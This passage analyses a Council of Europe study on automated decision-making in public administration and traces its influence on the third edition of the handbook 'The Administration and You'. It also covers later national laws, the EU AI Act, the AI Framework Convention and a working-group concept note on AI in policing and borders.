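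The second set of studies, published in 2026, covers eight European countries, the European Union, China and the United States. By including Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, it fills some of the largest gaps in the earlier survey. National experts answered six general questions and then solved seven hypothetical cases, on matters such as a refused application, a planning procedure and the detection of tax or welfare fraud. At a workshop in Rome in April 2024 they replaced one case, added another and revised the rest until each could arise in every legal system. Ferrari Zumbini explains that the method comes from comparative private law, where researchers have used it since 1993 to look beyond statutes to court rulings, scholarship and official practice.

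Hypothetical cases avoid the difficulty that arose with Belgium and Lithuania. An expert who is unsure whether a provision counts as legislation on ADM can still work out whether the applicant in the example would receive reasons or a hearing. However, the sample is smaller, and answers from eight European countries cannot show much about the other members of the Council of Europe. Each answer also depends on the expert who gave it.

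The main results support Wolswinkel. Most of the eleven systems neither defined automated administrative decisions nor had a general legal basis for them, and fully automated decisions remained relatively uncommon. Ferrari Zumbini finds a shared set of guarantees covering transparency, participation, reasons and human supervision, which courts and legislatures had adapted from ordinary administrative procedure or added to it. But Conticelli (2026) writes in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals* that people may have weaker procedural protection when AI is involved than when a civil servant handles the whole case.

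The project also adds details that change the survey's account of particular countries. Austria's Constitutional Court accepts automated decisions only under a specific law that makes the competent authority accountable for them. In the Netherlands, courts require authorities to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated system, which partly makes up for the lack of general legislation. The French ruling in the 2022 survey restricted access to an algorithm, but Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Council of State has otherwise read the right to disclosure broadly and does not let authorities use trade secrets as a reason to refuse disclosure when an algorithm affects someone's legal position.

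A survey that counts legal provisions can overstate how well people are protected in practice, as China's example shows. Its data protection law gives people rights to transparency, to an explanation and to refuse a decision made without human involvement, and these rights formally extend to decisions by public authorities. A yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded them as strong safeguards, yet Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had sued the government over an automated decision. In June 2022, local officials in Henan province assigned red COVID-19 health codes to hundreds of people who planned to protest over a banking fraud, which stopped them from travelling. Some mid-level officials were disciplined, but no senior officials were.

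Scholars make classification errors too. Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli list Türkiye among the countries that amended their general procedure laws for AI, but they cite only new institutions and a bill as evidence. Scarciglia (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the State*, doubts that a full comparison of legal systems is possible while AI is developing so quickly, and warns that researchers who interpret foreign law may distort it. Using national experts reduces that risk, but someone still has to fit their answers into common categories.

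### The law since 2022

Several bills that governments mentioned in 2022 have since progressed. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has permitted fully automated decisions since May 2023, but only if the case needs no individual discretion or an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must apply rules that people wrote in advance, so an authority cannot leave the decision to a learning-based system. Spain set up its AI supervisory agency in 2023.

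Latvia's government proposed a chapter on automated decisions for the Law on Administrative Liability in October 2024. Estonia, which has long preferred to regulate automation sector by sector, has been slower. Ferrari Zumbini describes its plan to add general rules to its procedure act as still in progress.

Italy later went further than any government in the survey had. Under Article 14 of its Law 132 of September 2025, public administrations are to use AI to work faster and better, provided that people can know how it operates and trace its use. AI may only support the official, who remains solely responsible for the decision. In the 2022 study's terms, Italy allows supportive use of AI and rules out determinative use. Wolswinkel's finding that dedicated AI law was generally lacking should therefore be cited with its date.

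The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when the governments replied. It entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions, which include certain forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For the uses that matter most to public authorities, including assessing welfare eligibility, school admissions, and asylum and visa applications, the duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Infantino and Bussani point out that almost every use on the high-risk list involves the state. But Ferrari Zumbini goes too far in describing AI used by public administrations as high-risk in general, because the list does not cover uses such as an ordinary municipal chatbot.

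Wolswinkel predicted that the Act would leave gaps because it concentrated on high-risk systems and on the companies that provide them. He was right about the focus on high-risk systems, but the final text places more duties on the public bodies that use them than the proposal he had read. These bodies must generally assess the effects on fundamental rights and register their use in an EU database, which are versions of the two instruments that the questionnaire left out. People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a conventional program that calculates benefits, like those behind several of the court cases from 2022, would still fall under administrative law and data protection law.

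The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers also adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024, and states could sign it from 5 September that year. The convention covers AI used by public authorities and by private parties acting on their behalf. It requires states to provide remedies and to assess risks to human rights, but leaves them much freedom in how they do so. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

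## How the study was used and received

Wolswinkel ended the study with advice on revising *The Administration and You*. He argued that the CDCJ could reconsider each of the handbook's 21 principles with automated decision-making in mind. Transparency, for example, now raises questions about explaining decisions and giving people access to software code. He also warned that general principles are not enough on their own. The term "AI" covers systems with quite different problems, so someone still has to work out what each principle requires in a particular setting.

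The handbook focuses on the relationship between an authority and an individual, and Wolswinkel suggested that other forms of accountability might also be necessary. He also wanted better coordination with data protection law and the proposed AI Act. In practice, the duty of sincere cooperation kept EU members from passing laws that conflicted with the proposal.

Wolswinkel's most demanding recommendation was that a revision of the handbook should draw more on the experience of member states and collect their best practices. The handbook works from the top down, taking each principle from Council of Europe treaties and recommendations and illustrating it with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. His advice is difficult to follow for AI, because he found that member states had hardly any law on it, but several did have useful rules on simpler automated systems.

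### The working group

According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, the CDCJ set up a small working group, CDCJ-ADMIN-AI, in 2022 to update the handbook and propose further work on AI. Its members were government representatives, independent consultants and experts from outside organisations. AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss organisation that studies the effects of algorithms on society, was a member, and the European Law Institute also took part.

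The group already had the task of updating the handbook when it first met on 3 November 2022, eleven days before the date on the provisional study, so the study did not cause the revision. The Council of Europe's *Draft Agenda* (2023) for the group's online meeting of 14 February 2023 lists the provisional text as a working document, which shows that the study reached the people revising the handbook. Members were to go through the handbook's principles, identify the issues and any case law for each, decide whether they needed more research, and appoint a lead member. They also had to consider whether there was enough evidence for a new principle.

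The group met online again in July. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2023) lists the final version of the study as a working document for the group's fourth and last meeting, held in Strasbourg on 28 and 29 September. The group finished updating the handbook there, and the CDCJ adopted the third edition in December 2023.

### The third edition of the handbook

The 2024 edition of the Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* discusses algorithms under 17 of its 21 principles, leaving out representation and assistance, time limits, interim protection and the execution of court decisions. This comes close to Wolswinkel's advice to reconsider every principle. The 17 include eight of the nine principles covered in his literature review and nine others, among them participation, administrative sanctions and liability. The additions are in the commentary, and the edition creates no new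 principle.

Like the study, the handbook covers algorithmic decisions made with any technology, whether the system supports an official or replaces one. But the group took its definition of AI from a 2019 recommendation by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights rather than from Wolswinkel. The recommendation describes AI as a set of techniques for improving the ability of machines to assist or replace human decision-making.

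Much of the new commentary is concrete enough for an official to apply:

| Principle | New guidance for authorities | Closest material in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawfulness | Generally avoid full automation where the authority has discretion | German and Norwegian restrictions; the doctrine against fettering discretion |
| 3. Objectivity and impartiality | Explain the logic of both the algorithm and the individual decision | The distinction between explaining a model and explaining a decision |
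| 4. Proportionality | Consider whether involving a competent official would be more proportionate than full automation | The same question, which Williams raised |
| 5. Legal certainty | Provide remedies for people who relied in good faith on wrong information from a chatbot | None |
| 10. Right to be heard | Offer another channel for facts and arguments that the algorithm cannot take into account | The debate on whether accuracy can make up for the loss of a hearing |
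| 15. Administrative sanctions | Involve an official before or after the decision, and improve or retrain a system that made an error | Latvia's limit on automated fines |
| 16. Liability | Remain liable for systems bought from others, and obtain enough documentation to understand them | Cobbe's argument about private developers |

Suppose again that a program refuses a woman a housing benefit. Under the commentary on Principle 13, the authority should tell her that an algorithmic system was involved and explain the system's purpose, the parameters it used and the logic behind the result. If the refusal significantly affects her rights or interests, she should be able to ask for a person to make or review the decision.

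Unlike Article 22 GDPR, this guidance applies to partly automated decisions and does not depend on personal data. It also covers companies, because the handbook defines "individuals" to include legal persons. That fits Wolswinkel's argument that privacy law alone is too narrow. French law requires more detail about the data and the parameters than the handbook does. The handbook also gives the woman no right she could enforce in court.

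The Council of Europe comes closest to Wolswinkel's recommendations on accountability beyond individual complaints. It encourages authorities to publish information about systems that may affect people, for example in a public directory. Each entry should include the system's purpose, the body responsible for it and a regularly updated summary of any impact assessment. Authorities should also test and monitor systems for discriminatory bias before and during use.

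Under the handbook, a sufficiently independent auditor should examine a system if it could significantly affect fundamental rights or if the authority lacks the expertise to assess it. Ombudspersons should receive the audits and have the expertise to use them. The handbook also encourages collective legal action and representation by organisations, which would help people who cannot challenge a complex system alone. Its wording on publishing audit results is inconsistent, since authorities "could" publish them where possible under Principle 17 but "should" do so, within the limits of the law, under Principle 18.

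Wolswinkel had not named any particular accountability mechanisms in his recommendations, so the group probably took these proposals from elsewhere.

The handbook covers software code and coordination with other laws in less detail. Wolswinkel had identified access to code as one dimension of transparency, but the commentary leaves open whether citizens can request it. The definition of official documents, which includes information "recorded in any form", may be broad enough to cover code. On data protection, the group added that an authority needs a clear legal basis, or the person's express consent, to reuse personal data for a new purpose in an algorithmic system. It did not mention the GDPR or the AI Act. Although the Act was not yet in force, a warning that more rules were coming would have helped readers in EU countries.

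Wolswinkel's advice on method had the least visible effect. None of the new passages on algorithms refers to a member state's legislation or a national court ruling. They omit Poland's practice of automating only positive visa decisions, the Latvian limit on fines and the Czech judgment on giving reasons.

The group added one European Court of Human Rights judgment on facial recognition, *Glukhin v. Russia*, from July 2023. The Russian authorities had used the technology to identify and later locate a man who had travelled with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The court found this particularly intrusive because his peaceful demonstration had endangered nobody. The case concerns the surveillance of a demonstrator, so it is of little use for automated decisions on benefits or permits.

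The handbook's usual sources could not fill the gap either, because none of the treaties and recommendations in its appendix is specifically about AI. Much of the new guidance therefore seems to rest on the judgement of the working group and the CDCJ rather than on binding texts or national examples.

### Traces of the study in the handbook

The handbook does not cite the study, and the ideas they share are weak evidence that it drew on the study, because most were already common in the literature. However, two phrases are identical. Wolswinkel discussed situations "where discretionary powers are conferred to public authorities", and the handbook's advice against full automation uses the same words, including the unusual "conferred to". Both texts also refer to "data that serve as input for the algorithm" when they discuss accuracy. In both texts, the first phrase appears under the principle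 of lawfulness and the second under objectivity.

The drafters therefore very likely worked from the study when they wrote those two passages. Both phrases come from Wolswinkel's literature review. The governments' answers, which made the study comparative, may have informed the group's discussions but left no similar trace in the handbook.

### Policing, justice and borders

At the plenary meeting where it approved the study for publication, the CDCJ also asked the working group for proposals on AI in policing, the administration of justice and border control, and on automated communication with the public. The group replied in the Council of Europe's *Draft Concept Note Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Policing* (2023).

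It proposed that the CDCJ draft a recommendation on policing, justice and borders. In these areas the authority has far more power than the person affected, and a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or a fair trial. One of its examples is iBorderCtrl, an experimental EU-funded system used at border crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The system analysed travellers' facial movements for signs of lying and sent those it classified as dishonest to human guards.

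The group also described how the Dutch tax authorities had used a self-learning algorithm to create fraud risk profiles in childcare services, after which families faced fines on mere suspicion. A much less drastic Estonian system uses satellite images to check whether beneficiaries have mown their grass by the deadline, but an official deals with those who have not.

The concept note does not cite Wolswinkel's study, and one error suggests that the group made little use of it here. The note describes France's DataJust project on injury compensation as in use, although Wolswinkel had reported that the Ministry of Justice had decided to abandon it. The group also wrote that it knew of no other organisation intending to work in this field, which is surprising because the proposed AI Act already classified many uses of AI in law enforcement, migration and justice as high-risk.

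On communication, the group preferred to cover chatbots in the handbook rather than separately. Generative chatbots, which compose their answers with language models trained on huge amounts of text, became prominent only after governments had answered Wolswinkel's questionnaire. The handbook repeats almost word for word the concept note's warning that a chatbot may imitate human conversation so well that people cannot recognise it as one. This part of the revision clearly came from the group's own work.

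The Council of Europe group also raised the possibility of a new principle on chatbots, because leaving people no way to communicate with an official could affect their human dignity. Under Principle 8 of the handbook, people who have difficulty with digital tools should be able to choose traditional channels, including direct contact with officials, but this does not cover people who can use a chatbot and would rather speak to a person.

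Work on the proposed recommendation has been slow. The CDCJ decided to start with a feasibility study on whether a new instrument is needed. The Council of Europe's *Call for tender* set a deadline of 27 May 2026 for consultants to apply to prepare the study, three years after the concept note.

### Reception outside the committee

There is little evidence that anyone outside the Council of Europe used the study. The Dutch government has considered adding rules on algorithmic decisions to the General Administrative Law Act, and its reflection document on the subject cites Wolswinkel's inaugural lecture. The citation suggests that Dutch policymakers knew his earlier work on algorithms, but the lecture predates the study, so the citation does not show that they used the study.

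The study's ideas could reach a wider public, probably mainly through the handbook, which the Council of Europe wrote for officials, lawyers, judges, ombudspersons and legislators. Any such influence would be hard to trace, because a judge who relied on the handbook's advice about automation and discretion would cite the handbook, which does not direct readers to Wolswinkel.
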